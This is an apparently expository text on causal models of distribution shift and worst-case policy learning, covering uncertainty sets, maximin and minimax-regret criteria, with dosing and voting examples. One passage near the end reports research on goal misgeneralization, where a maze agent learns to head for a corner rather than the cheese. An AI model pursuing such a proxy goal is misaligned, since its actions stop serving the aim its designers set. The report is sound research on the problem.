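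The second definition is meant to pick out changes whose results can be computed from the original data. If f is known, each record gives the old X and Y − f(X), which is everything that H and N_Y contributed to Y. A preserving intervention computes the new X from the old X and fresh noise with a stated distribution, so it requires no further information about H. The assignment X := Nₓ fails because the data contain only the sum of H and Nₓ, whose distribution does not generally determine the distribution of Nₓ alone.

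With X := 3H the difficulty is worse, because H has no known unit. Suppose the hidden variable is instead H′ = 2H and enters both equations with a coefficient of one half. The observed data are the same, but after the intervention X := 3H′, the average of Y is 1.17x instead of 1.33x. Christiansen and colleagues use a model of this type to show that, with interventions like these, training data may not be enough to identify even an approximately best predictor.

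In the running example, an environment with γₑ = 0 is confounding-removing. X₁ then consists only of its own noise and is unrelated to the reward.

### Changes that are not interventions on the model

*Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) defines an intervention in general as any modification of the mechanisms that gives a new model over the same variables, and acknowledges that this covers the change from any model to any other with those variables. Richens and Everitt observe that mixtures of hard interventions can produce any distribution over the environment's variables. Each hard intervention fixes all the variables at one combination of values, and the mixture gives each combination any desired probability. Such a change leaves none of the old mechanisms in place, so calling a change an intervention is informative only if we also say which mechanisms it leaves unchanged.

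Richens and Everitt name two kinds of change that do not fit naturally even under this definition, selection bias and a change in the set of variables. They set aside changes to the agent's objective as "task shifts". They assume only that a robust agent must cope at least with interventions, not that every change it meets is one.

Selection changes which cases enter the data but leaves every mechanism unchanged. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes it as a rejection step, in which a case generated by the model is kept only if it meets some condition. In the paper's example, a car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and a mechanic sees only cars that failed to start. If each part fails independently in 10% of cars, then 19% of cars fail to start. Among these cars the two faults are no longer independent,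 because if the starter works, the battery must be flat.

Charging the battery gets a car going whenever the starter works, which is true of 0.09/0.19, or 47%, of the mechanic's cars. An intervention that adds an arrow from battery to starter can reproduce the data, in which no car with a charged battery has a working starter, but it wrongly implies that charging the battery will never get a car going. Chen and colleagues get the right answer by leaving the assignments unchanged and letting the two noise terms be dependent. They also prove that an SCM without a selection step cannot in general represent everything about an SCM that has one.

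The order of selection and intervention also matters. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Selection Meets Intervention*, imagine a trial in which blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the population, each uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. Both contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and the trial enrols only patients for whom the two add up to at least 3. A treatment then lowers glucose by 0.5. Among untreated patients with a glucose level of 1.5, hearing ranges from 1.5 to 2. Treated patients with that level had a level of 2 before treatment, so their hearing ranges from 1 to 2. The treatment therefore changes the relation between the two variables without affecting anyone's hearing. Standard methods, which assume that selection comes after treatment, would conclude that hearing affects glucose.

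Adding a variable differs from intervening on an existing one, because there is no old assignment to replace. If the hospital in the dosing example introduces a second drug, the original model has no mechanism for how patients respond to it. A variable that existed all along but went unmeasured is easier to handle, since the modeller can include it from the start as a hidden variable. Losing an input is easier still, and Richens and Everitt count masking something the agent used to observe as a local intervention.

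The reward has an assignment, so replacing that assignment is formally an intervention. It is treated separately because a reward often combines a fact about the world with a judgement about its worth. Suppose a hospital decides to subtract 0.3 for every high dose because of its side effects. Giving everyone the high dose now scores 0.3 and giving everyone the low dose scores 0.4, so their order is reversed even though patients respond as before. The hospital can recompute every reward under the new rule because the log contains each patient's dose and response. It could not do this if the drug itself had begun to work differently.

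## Environments as perturbed versions of one model

When a policy has to work in several hospitals or regions, each place has its own altered version of the model. Saengkyongam and colleagues represent all of these versions with the model S(π, e), in which the environment e can change the functions that produce U and X but not the function f that produces the reward.

The noise terms have the same distribution in every environment. Their effect on the variables can still differ between environments, because an indexed function can transform its noise term. For example, the worse instrument that tripled the noise in X₁ corresponds to the function U + 3N₁.

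The main assumption is that f is the same in every environment. An environment can affect the reward only by changing U and X, so anything learned about f from one environment's log holds in the others. A hospital that receives a weaker batch of the drug would fall outside the family, because the batch changes f. A modeller can sometimes bring such a case back in by adding a covariate. For example, if the drug works less well in one region because patients there have poorer kidney function, including kidney function in X turns a change in the reward mechanism into a change in X. The framework can be used without knowing the functions or the full graph. Its only structural requirement is that the model has the form of S(π, e).

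### The environment node

The graph for the whole family has an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's assignment uses the first in at least one environment. A single environment may have fewer arrows. For example, U has no effect on X₁ when γₑ = 0. The square node e points to every variable whose assignment differs between environments. It has no arrow into R because the reward mechanism is fixed.

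Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced a similar device, the selection diagram, in 2011. It adds "selection nodes" to a causal graph, each pointing to a variable whose mechanism may differ between two populations. Despite their name, these nodes do not represent filtering cases out of the data. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a patient's age affects both the drug prescribed and the outcome. A selection node points to age because countries differ in their age distributions.

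Pearl and Bareinboim use the diagram to determine whether a causal quantity in a target population can be computed from data gathered in another. Their method requires knowing the graph and where the populations differ. Saengkyongam and colleagues require neither and allow many environments instead of two, but they assume that any relation that stays the same across the training environments will also hold in the new ones.

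### Which environments the family contains

The training data come from the observed environments, which are only part of the full collection, and each record is labelled with its environment. In Saengkyongam and colleagues' study of warfarin dosing, the label roughly corresponds to the continent where the data were collected. The modeller has to specify the unseen environments, and might allow every real value of γₑ and αₑ or only values within some range.

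Saengkyongam and colleagues also require full support, meaning that the observed covariates must have positive density over their entire range in every environment. Otherwise a policy could be applied to patients unlike any in the log, and no assumption about mechanisms would determine their expected reward. A children's hospital violates the condition if the training hospitals treat only adults. An environment that fixes X₂ at 3 for everybody also violates it.

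Normal noise guarantees full support in the running example, but this can be of little practical use. If αₑ = 0 in training, about one case in a billion has X₂ above 6. If αₑ = 10 in a new environment, nearly every case does. With a realistic amount of data, a policy for the new environment depends on extrapolation, for example from the assumption that the reward is linear in X₂.

The environments in S(π, e) are fixed labels without probabilities. This is enough to define a policy's lowest expected reward in any environment, but its average reward across environments requires a distribution. The marker-based policy's average reward of 0.82, for example, assumed that one hospital in ten was reversed. A modeller can add a distribution by making the environment a random variable, E, with its own assignment E := N_E, and letting the functions for U and X take E as an input. Saengkyongam and colleagues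 show that this is a special case of the fixed version, since the environments can be treated as fixed once they have been drawn.

### A fixed reward mechanism with a changing reward

Keeping f the same everywhere does not keep the reward predictable from what the policy observes. For any observed covariates x and action a,

pₑ(r | x, a) = ∫ p(r | x, u, a) pₑ(u | x) du.

The first factor under the integral is the reward mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The second is the distribution of the hidden variable among cases that look alike, which can vary between environments. In the running example, U has the same distribution in every environment, but its distribution given X₁ depends on γₑ. The next table covers cases with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 0.5 that receive action 0.

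| γₑ | Average of U | Average reward | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

If U were also known to be 1, the average reward would be 1.5 and its variance 1 in all four rows. The other parameter, αₑ, does not affect the table because it changes how often X₂ = 0.5 occurs, but not the reward that follows. Two environments can therefore have very different covariates and still agree on the best action for each patient. They can also disagree when their covariates are similar. X₁ and X₂ even have the same joint distribution under γₑ = 1 and γₑ = −1 if αₑ is the same, so inspecting the covariates would not reveal the reversal.

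### Balls around the training distribution

The set over which one takes the worst case is called the uncertainty set. Most work on robust policies builds it without any causal model, as a ball containing every distribution Q within some distance δ of the training distribution P. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)),

which is infinite if Q gives positive probability to something that never happens under P. Another is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. It allows new values, as long as they lie close to old ones.

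A ball needs no graph and has only one parameter, its radius, which researchers can set by measuring how far parts of the training data differ from the whole. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, accept that a KL ball may be a good model when the uncertainty amounts to small perturbations around the training data. Their objection is that balls also contain implausible distributions, such as ones with negative ages or enormous changes in how outcomes depend on covariates. (The negative ages are a problem for Wasserstein balls. A KL ball rules them out if the training data do.)

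In the dosing example, a causal uncertainty set could keep the share of carriers at 60% and let the marker agree with the variant with any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. By comparison, a KL ball around the training hospitals' joint distribution of the marker and the right dose would need a radius of at least 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76, to include the region with the reversed marker.

| Policy | Training hospitals | Worst case in the causal set | Worst case in the KL ball |
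|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High dose for everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worst-case score of the high dose falls to 0 because the ball also contains a population with no carriers, at a divergence of only 0.92. Over the whole ball, giving everyone the high dose therefore has a worse worst case than following the marker, and no policy can guarantee a better score than a coin toss. A smaller ball excludes too much. With a radius of 0.1, following the marker never scores below about 0.74, but the ball no longer contains the region where it scores 0.1. A single radius cannot allow a large change in one mechanism while excluding a moderate change in another.

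The causal set gives the more useful answer here because the example is built to satisfy its assumptions. If the share of carriers could fall to 20%, its guarantee of 0.6 for the high dose would be false. Causal sets can also be too cautious. Singh and colleagues criticise methods that protect against interventions of any size, since changes are usually limited in practice.

### Parametric shifts

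*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses parameters to limit the size of each change. In its main example, a model predicts whether a patient has a disease from the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there was one. The order is informative because doctors test sick patients more often. The model's predictions could therefore be less accurate at a hospital with a different testing policy.

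In a simplified model without age, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Thams and colleagues change the log-odds of a test, log(p/(1 − p)), by adding δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones. Adding 1 to both raises the testing rates to 88% and 50%. If δ₀ and δ₁ are unlimited, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Bounding them excludes this absurd policy, and a further constraint can keep the two changes similar.

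*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) instead looks for the subpopulation of the existing data on which a model performs worst. Thams and colleagues show that the size of this subpopulation can be hard to choose. Since 27% of the healthy patients had a test and 27% of the sick patients had none, a search over subpopulations containing 20% of each group can select only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, which gives the same absurd hospital.

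The graph matters in deciding which factor of the distribution to change. One could also factorise the distribution so that age depends on testing, and then change the testing rates while keeping the distribution of age given testing fixed. The calculation would be mathematically valid, but it would imply that a new testing policy changes the patients' ages.

To find the worst δ, one could reweight the training records to imitate each shift, but large weights make the estimates unstable, and the search is hard in general. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation instead:

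E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

Both g and H are computed from the training data. For a uniform change in testing, g is the average covariance between the loss and the test order among patients with the same age and disease status. This is because a small δ raises a testing probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, and each additional test changes the expected loss by the difference in expected loss between tested and untested patients. The product of these two quantities is the covariance times δ. Maximizing the quadratic over all δ up to a given length is not a convex problem, but it can be solved efficiently.

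They tested this on a classifier that infers gender from computer-generated images of faces, for which they could simulate any shift and measure the true accuracy. The shifts altered how attributes such as baldness, lipstick and age go together, using 31 parameters and a maximum length of 2 for δ. Over 100 simulations, the shifts found by the approximation lowered accuracy from 0.912 to 0.874 on average, compared with 0.889 for those found by reweighting. The approximation found the more damaging shift 96% of the time and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for reweighting. Its estimate of the resulting accuracy, 0.863, was close to the true value, whereas the reweighting estimate for its own shifts was 0.821. With a maximum length of 8, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average.

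The method evaluates a fixed predictor and requires the variables involved in the shift to be observed. It can change how often bald people appear, but not what a bald person looks like in a photograph. Thams and colleagues also warn that a reassuring worst-case result is misleading if the chosen shifts omit important real changes.

### Bounds on coefficients and noise

Avery and colleagues extend the idea from predictors to policies. They use linear structural equation models, in which an uncertain variable W with parents z has the form

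W = β₀ + Σ β_z z + (ε + μ)σ.

Here ε is noise whose distribution is estimated from the training data, and μ and σ shift and rescale it. The uncertainty set contains every model whose coefficients, noise parameters and resulting values of W lie within stated bounds. In the motivating example, a hospital analyst knows that LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes but not by how much, and wants a prescribing policy that works well across the plausible range of effect sizes.

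The bounds can come from the literature or from data. An analyst can fit the equations separately to each city or period and take the smallest and largest estimates of each coefficient. If a coefficient is 0.05 in one city and 0.1 in another, its range is 0.05 to 0.1. To decide which mechanisms need a range, Avery and colleagues test whether a variable is independent of the dataset label given its parents. If it is, the mechanism appears stable and they leave it fixed. Ranges estimated from data cover only the variation among the observed environments, so a new city with a coefficient of 0.2 would lie outside the set.

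Evaluating a policy then becomes a constrained optimisation problem, or mathematical program:

minimise E[Y] over the uncertain β, μ and σ, subject to a lower and an upper bound on each of them and on each uncertain W.

The equations are difficult to handle because they contain products of unknowns, since a coefficient may multiply a parent that itself depends on uncertain coefficients. Avery and colleagues replace each such product with a new variable. Suppose M lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the reward Y is cM, with c between 0.5 and 1. They replace cM with v in the program and add the constraint 0.5M ≤ v ≤ M, which is linear in v and M. The minimum is v = 0.2, at M = 0.4, the same as for the original product. These bounds hold only if M is not negative, so they first rescale the data to lie between 0 and 1.

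For binary variables, the equation gives the log-odds, and three straight segments approximate the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. The approximation is rough. At log-odds of −2, it gives a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.12.

To learn a policy, Avery and colleagues first find the worst-case model and then the best policy for that model. This order works only if the worst case does not depend on the policy. They prove that it does not, assuming that the variables are non-negative, that every action occurs in every context in the log, that the worst mechanisms for different variables can occur together, and that the parents of each uncertain variable are identified. The dosing example fails the last condition because the marker's parent is the unmeasured variant, and its worst case does depend on the policy. The worst region is the reversed one for a policy that follows the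 marker and the training region for a policy that does the opposite.

Avery and colleagues test the method against a standard KL ball and a "factored" version with separate radii for the covariates and the outcome. The first dataset is synthetic, with nine covariates and three actions that act on one of them. Most coefficients vary from −3 to 3, and two from −30 to 30. There are five training datasets and five test datasets, and the methods may use the test covariates but not the test outcomes. The main measure is bias, the estimated worst-case reward minus the actual one. They take the actual worst-case reward to be the lowest reward in 1,000 simulated datasets.

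The second dataset comes from a field experiment on voting in Michigan's 2006 primary election. The actions are to do nothing or to send one of four letters, ranging from a simple encouragement to vote to a list of the recipient's and the neighbours' voting records. The reward is 1 if the person votes and 0 otherwise, minus a simulated mailing cost that varies by city. Five cities are used for training and five for testing, and the actual worst case is the city with the lowest reward.

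The causal method had the smallest bias on both datasets, and its advantage on the synthetic data grew with the amount of uncertainty. The results for learning were less clear. On the synthetic data, the factored method failed to converge, and the policies from the standard ball varied more between runs than those from the causal method. With a little added noise, or with nonlinear equations, neither KL method converged. On the voting data, however, the causal method's policies were no better than those from the KL methods, and were slightly worse at some sample sizes.

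This difference between evaluation and learning may arise because a change in how common each type of patient or voter is alters a policy's average reward, but not which action is best for each type. A poor model of the covariates would therefore harm evaluation more than learning.

The synthetic test favours the causal method, since linear equations with coefficients in ranges generated the data. Avery and colleagues examined how far the results depend on such agreement:

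| What they got wrong on purpose | Effect on the estimated worst case |
|---|---|
| Arrows in the graph, rewired at random | More variable as more arrows are wrong |
| Which mechanisms are uncertain | More variable |
| The shape of the noise distribution | Little effect, with slightly more bias on synthetic data |
| The probability curve for two-valued variables | Slightly more variable |

Nonlinear relations among the covariates had little effect on evaluation as long as the reward stayed linear. When the reward was the sine of a linear expression, which no straight line fits well, the causal method's evaluations became less accurate but still tended to be more accurate than those of the KL balls, and the policies it learned became much worse.

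Avery and colleagues could also compare their method with the quadratic approximation of Thams and colleagues, but only for the random policy that had generated the data. Evaluating a new policy with the approximation would require listing every treatment for every combination of its parents' values. The two methods performed about equally on the voting data, and the causal method did better on the synthetic data.

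### Putting a ball around part of the model

A set can also combine the two approaches, using a graph to choose what may change and a distance to limit how much. Singh and colleagues define such a set for a group of variables Z:

Q(v) = ν(z) P(all other variables | z), with D(ν‖P(Z)) ≤ δ.

Only the distribution of Z changes, from P(Z) to some ν within the ball. In the dosing example, Z could be the variant if the hospitals recorded it. With the KL divergence and a radius of 0.1, the share of carriers could then fall from 60% to about 38%, and the value of giving everyone the high dose would fall with it. Following the marker would still score 0.9, because the marker's accuracy stays fixed. The set cannot include the reversed marker, because Singh and colleagues restrict the changes to variables without parents to keep the optimisation manageable. They also assume no hidden confounders.

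In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) put a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the noise terms and keep every function fixed. Each environment is therefore a noise distribution, whereas Saengkyongam and colleagues fix the noise distribution and let the functions vary. In the running example, the ball could include a change in αₑ, which amounts to a shift in the noise of X₂, but not a change in γₑ, which alters a function. Felekis and colleagues also have a different purpose, which is to keep a mapping between a detailed causal model and a simpler one accurate when the noise changes. They too assume that there are no hidden confounders.

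*Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses "causal" in a narrower sense. Its ball of distributions is defined by a variant of the Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions by moving each old case to a new one. The new covariates must be independent of the old outcome given the old covariates. In the dosing example, where the outcome is the right dose, reversing every patient's marker meets this requirement, but reversing it only for patients who need the high dose does not, because whose covariates change then depends on the outcome. Zhang and Wang also add a term that excludes worst cases concentrated on a few isolated points, which they consider unrealistic for quantities such as product demand. Their method needs no causal graph, but it cannot hold a particular mechanism fixed, such as the drug's effect on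 carriers.

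## Worst-case expected reward as a criterion for policies

Once a modeller has chosen an uncertainty set, a policy has one expected reward for each environment in it, and comparing two policies means comparing two lists of numbers. Saengkyongam and colleagues reduce each list to its lowest entry. For a set of environments ℰ, they define the robust policy value of π as

V_ℰ(π) = inf over e in ℰ of E_{π,e}[R],

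where E_{π,e}[R] is the expected reward of π in environment e. The infimum is the highest number that none of these expected rewards falls below, and it equals the minimum if some environment attains it. The maximin problem is to find the policy with the highest robust value.

The worst case is taken over environments, not patients. Within each environment, the expected reward is an average over patients, so a policy with a high robust value may still give some patients in every hospital the wrong dose.

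### Two policies in the running example

Let αₑ = 0, and let γ = 1 in training. As before, the best policy in training takes action 0 when X₂ + X₁/2 is positive. A more cautious policy ignores X₁ and takes action 0 when X₂ is positive.

Both policies have the same form. Each computes a score T and receives W = X₂ + U, plus noise, if T is positive, and −W, plus noise, if T is negative. T and W are jointly normal with mean 0, so the average of W given T = t is t · Cov(T, W)/Var(T). The average size of T, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Together these give

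expected reward = √(2/π) · Cov(T, W)/sd(T).

For T = X₂ + X₁/2, the covariance is 1 + γ/2 and the variance is 1 + (γ² + 1)/4, so the expected reward is √(2/π) · (2 + γ)/√(γ² + 5). For T = X₂, the covariance and variance are both 1 for every γ, so the expected reward is always √(2/π), or about 0.798.

| γ | Policy using X₁ and X₂ | Policy using X₂ alone | Best policy for that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
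| 1 | 0.977 | 0.798 | 0.977 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.874 |
| 0.25 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| −1 | 0.326 | 0.798 | 0.977 |

The two policies have equal expected reward when (2 + γ)² = γ² + 5, which gives γ = 0.25. Above this value the policy that uses both covariates is better, and below it the policy that uses X₂ alone is better. Which policy has the higher robust value therefore depends on the set of environments. If γ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the robust value is 0.871 for the policy that uses both covariates and 0.798 for the policy that uses X₂ alone. If γ can fall to 0, the values are 0.714 and 0.798. If γ can be any real number, the policy that uses both covariates has a robust value of −0.798, which its expected reward approaches as γ goes to minus infinity but never reaches.

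A third policy may do better than both. If γ lies between 0.5 and 1, reducing the weight on X₁ from 0.5 to 0.4 gives an expected reward of 0.874 at γ = 0.5 and more at every higher γ. No policy can exceed 0.874 at γ = 0.5, so this one solves the maximin problem. By the same argument, using X₂ alone solves it whenever the set of environments includes γ = 0, where X₁ is pure noise. No policy can exceed 0.798 there, and the X₂ policy earns 0.798 in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues generalise this argument into a theorem about policies that use only stable information.

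### An opponent who picks the environment

The maximin problem can be read as a game in which the decision maker announces a policy and an opponent then picks the environment where that policy has the lowest expected reward. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* describes the standard version, a zero-sum game between a statistician and nature. The opponent is a way to find the minimum, so the game does not assume that hospitals are hostile.

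The reward that the decision maker can guarantee depends on who moves first. Suppose that γ is either −1 or 1. If the opponent had to choose γ first and reveal it, the decision maker could use X₁ with the correct sign and earn 0.977 in either case. A decision maker who moves first can guarantee only 0.798.

The gap closes if the opponent can choose at random and reveals only the probabilities. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin to choose between γ = −1 and γ = 1. The covariates have the same distribution in both environments, so the two opposite predictions of U cancel. The best reply is then to ignore X₁, which gives an expected reward of 0.798. No policy can guarantee more, because a policy's worst-case expected reward cannot exceed its average under the coin toss. The policy that uses X₂ alone is therefore maximin here too, even though X₁ is informative in both environments.

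John von Neumann proved that the two orders of play give the same value whenever both players have finitely many options and may randomise. MIT's lecture notes *Minimax Procedures* explain that the opponent then has a least favourable prior, the distribution over environments that hurts the decision maker most, and that the worst-case solution is the best policy for that prior. The statistician Abraham Wald extended such results beyond the finite case and showed in *Statistical Decision Functions* that worst-case solutions exist under rather weak conditions. In these games, choosing by the worst case amounts to maximising average reward under probabilities that reflect pessimism instead of evidence.

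### Averages, quantiles and regret

Someone with a credible distribution over environments can choose the policy with the highest average reward, or compare policies by a quantile of their reward. A policy's 10% quantile is the reward level it falls below in a tenth of environments. Comparing quantiles ignores how low the reward is in that tenth.

Regret needs no distribution over environments. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same environment:

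regret of π in e = (highest expected reward of any policy in e) − E_{π,e}[R].

The minimax-regret criterion selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The next table applies all these criteria to the running example, with γ between 0 and 1. The average and the quantiles are calculated with every value in that range equally likely.

| Criterion | Policy using X₁ and X₂ | Policy using X₂ alone | Better policy |
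|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 0.714 | 0.798 | X₂ alone |
| 10% quantile | 0.749 | 0.798 | X₂ alone |
| Median | 0.871 | 0.798 | X₁ and X₂ |
| Average | 0.862 | 0.798 | X₁ and X₂ |
| Largest regret | 0.084 | 0.179 | X₁ and X₂ |

Minimax regret and maximin select different policies because the best achievable reward differs between environments. Ignoring X₁ loses reward at γ = 1, where X₁ would have helped, but this loss doesn't affect the lowest reward. Among policies that add some multiple of X₁ to X₂, a weight of about 0.28 has the smallest maximum regret, 0.029. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, points out that the two criteria coincide when the best achievable reward is the same in every environment. If γ can only be −1 or 1, this condition holds and both criteria select the policy that uses only X₂.

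The disagreement is clearer in a smaller example, where a variable policy has an expected reward of 1 in one environment and 10 in another, while a steady policy has an expected reward of 2 in both.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable policy | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady policy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Maximin selects the steady policy, while minimax regret selects the variable one. The variable policy also has the higher average reward unless environment A has a probability above 8/9. If randomising between the two is possible, maximin still always selects the steady policy, but minimax regret selects the variable policy with probability 8/9.

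This difference over randomising matters in practice for learning from logs. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives an example in which a log contains only action 0, which always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and the log is the same in both. Under maximin, the best policy never takes action 1, because action 0 guarantees 1/2. The largest regret of that policy is also 1/2, and choosing between the actions with a fair coin reduces it to 1/4. A single trial of action 1 would reveal the environment and make zero regret possible from then on.

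The same balancing applies when hidden confounding leaves the effect of a treatment uncertain. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the policy with the smallest maximum regret treats everyone or no one with given covariates if the sign of the effect is certain, and randomises if it is not. Suppose the effect lies between −1 and 3. Treating a patient with probability p gives a regret of 3(1 − p) if the effect is 3, and of p if it is −1. The maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at p = 3/4, where it is 3/4, compared with 1 if everyone is treated.

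Minimax regret is an established criterion in climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) evaluates 100 candidate policies in 100 states of the world, where each policy is the best for one of the states. The paper selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret and also compares the policies by average regret.

### The case for worst-case choice

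In Wald's decision theory, a planner can list the possible states of the world but doesn't know which is true. The planner scores each rule for turning data into actions by its expected result in each state, taken over the samples that might occur. The planner then discards any rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. These steps are largely undisputed, but several rules usually remain, and Manski writes that there is no clearly best way to choose among them. Wald claimed only that the worst-case solution is, in general, reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

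Leonard Savage, who introduced regret in 1951, objected that this last step can make evidence useless. Suppose a standard treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one might cure any proportion. If the new treatment's true cure rate is 40%, any rule that can adopt it after a successful trial will occasionally do so, because a finite trial can mislead, and the rule's expected cure rate will be below one half. Only a rule that never adopts the new treatment guarantees an expected cure rate of one half, so maximin recommends ignoring the trial. Minimax regret also counts the patients who miss out on a better treatment. Manski reports that in common trials with equal groups, it leads to approximately the rule of choosing whichever treatment did better.

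This criticism applies when the worst case is taken over the same thing the data describe. Saengkyongam and colleagues hold the reward mechanism fixed and take the worst case only over the other mechanisms, so more data about the reward mechanism still improve the policy. The criticism applies again if the modeller also takes the worst case over every reward mechanism that a finite log has not strictly ruled out.

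When policies are ranked by their largest regret, an option that nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others, which the statistician Herman Chernoff considered a serious defect in 1954. Adding a policy that pays 11 in environment A and 0 in environment B to the two policies above makes the largest regrets 10 for the variable policy, 9 for the steady one and 10 for the new one. Without randomising, the choice therefore switches from the variable policy to the steady one. A policy's robust value doesn't change when other candidates are added. Manski replies that this kind of consistency matters only if violating it lowers welfare, and when a single option minimises the maximum regret, no other option dominates it. Nehring goes further and argues that robust choice inevitably depends on context, and that its violations of the usual consistency conditions are legitimate.

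The most developed argument for worst-case choice derives it from conditions on preferences. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a $100 bet on either colour from the known urn to a bet on either colour from the unknown one. No single probability of black for the unknown urn can explain this, because the probabilities of black and red would both have to be below one half, but they must sum to one.

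Gilboa and Schmeidler consider preferences over acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. A policy is such an act, since it determines a reward once the covariates, the hidden variables and the noise have their values. Three of their conditions are common in decision theory:

- The decision maker can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive.
- Small enough changes in the odds of a mixture don't reverse a strict preference.
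- An act whose outcome is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

The fourth condition, uncertainty aversion, requires that if two acts are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. For the unknown urn, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. In the dosing example, the coin toss that guaranteed 0.5 in every hospital hedges in the same way.

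The fifth condition, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act leaves their ranking unchanged. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act, and worst-case choice violates that stronger requirement. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether to use the original policy or one that pays 10 in environment A and 1 in B. The variable policy then has an expected reward of 5.5 in both environments, while the steady policy has 6 in A and 1.5 in B. The steady policy had the higher minimum before mixing but has the lower one afterwards. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom because the classical version ignores hedging.

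They prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the decision maker ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over C. Convexity means that C contains every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures does not change the robust policy value, because a policy's average expected reward over a set of environments is never below its lowest expected reward in that set.

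The theorem supports the form of the criterion but not any particular set of environments. C describes the decision maker's preferences, and if it contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. The five conditions therefore permit worst-case choice but do not require caution. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, also dispute the evidence from the urns. They suggest that people have a habit that serves them well in life, where someone else may be able to rig the odds, and that they carry it over to experiments where nobody can.

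### When one environment dictates the choice

A single extreme environment can determine the result of a maximin comparison. If the dosing example includes hospitals where both doses are always wrong, every policy has the same worst-case expected reward, so maximin can't distinguish between them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) reports this effect in simulated training. An agent searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. It can earn nearly the best average reward by learning to go to the corner, but it then fails when the cheese is elsewhere. One remedy is to train with an adversary that selects mazes hard for the current policy. When the adversary selected for low reward, in most runs the cheese was unreachable in around 80% of the mazes it collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with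 the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly in every kind of maze, including the ordinary ones.

An adversary that selects mazes for high regret has no reason to choose impossible ones, because every policy has zero regret there. In the experiments, training against such adversaries was better than ordinary training at producing agents that went to the cheese, though it did not always succeed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is within ε of the best expected reward under any distribution over the mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, so that zero regret is achievable. This guarantee does not extend to a policy that cannot observe γ. When γ can be −1 or 1, the smallest maximum regret such a policy can achieve is 0.179.

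The other remedy is to leave impossible or absurd environments out of the set. The ranking of policies can then depend on where the set's boundary lies. If the lowest γ in the set is 0.3, the policy that uses X₁ and X₂ has a robust value of 0.813, which is higher than that of the policy that uses X₂ alone. If the lowest γ is 0.2, its robust value is 0.782, which is lower than that of the X₂ policy. A modeller who finds it hard to assign probabilities to values of γ may find it just as hard to say exactly where the possible values end.

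### When some probabilities are known

The maximin choice does not depend on how likely each environment is. In the dosing example, following the marker has a higher average reward than giving everyone the high dose if the marker is reversed in fewer than 37.5% of hospitals. The maximin policy is to give everyone the high dose even if the marker is reversed in only one hospital in a thousand.

The usual reply is to replace the set of environments with a set of distributions over environments, all consistent with the known probabilities, and to choose the policy with the highest worst-case average reward over that set. Manski notes that statisticians call this rule Γ-maximin, and that it is the rule Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms describe. If health officials know that at most 20% of hospitals have a reversed marker, the lowest average reward from following the marker is 0.74, against 0.6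 for the high dose, so the recommendation changes to following the marker.

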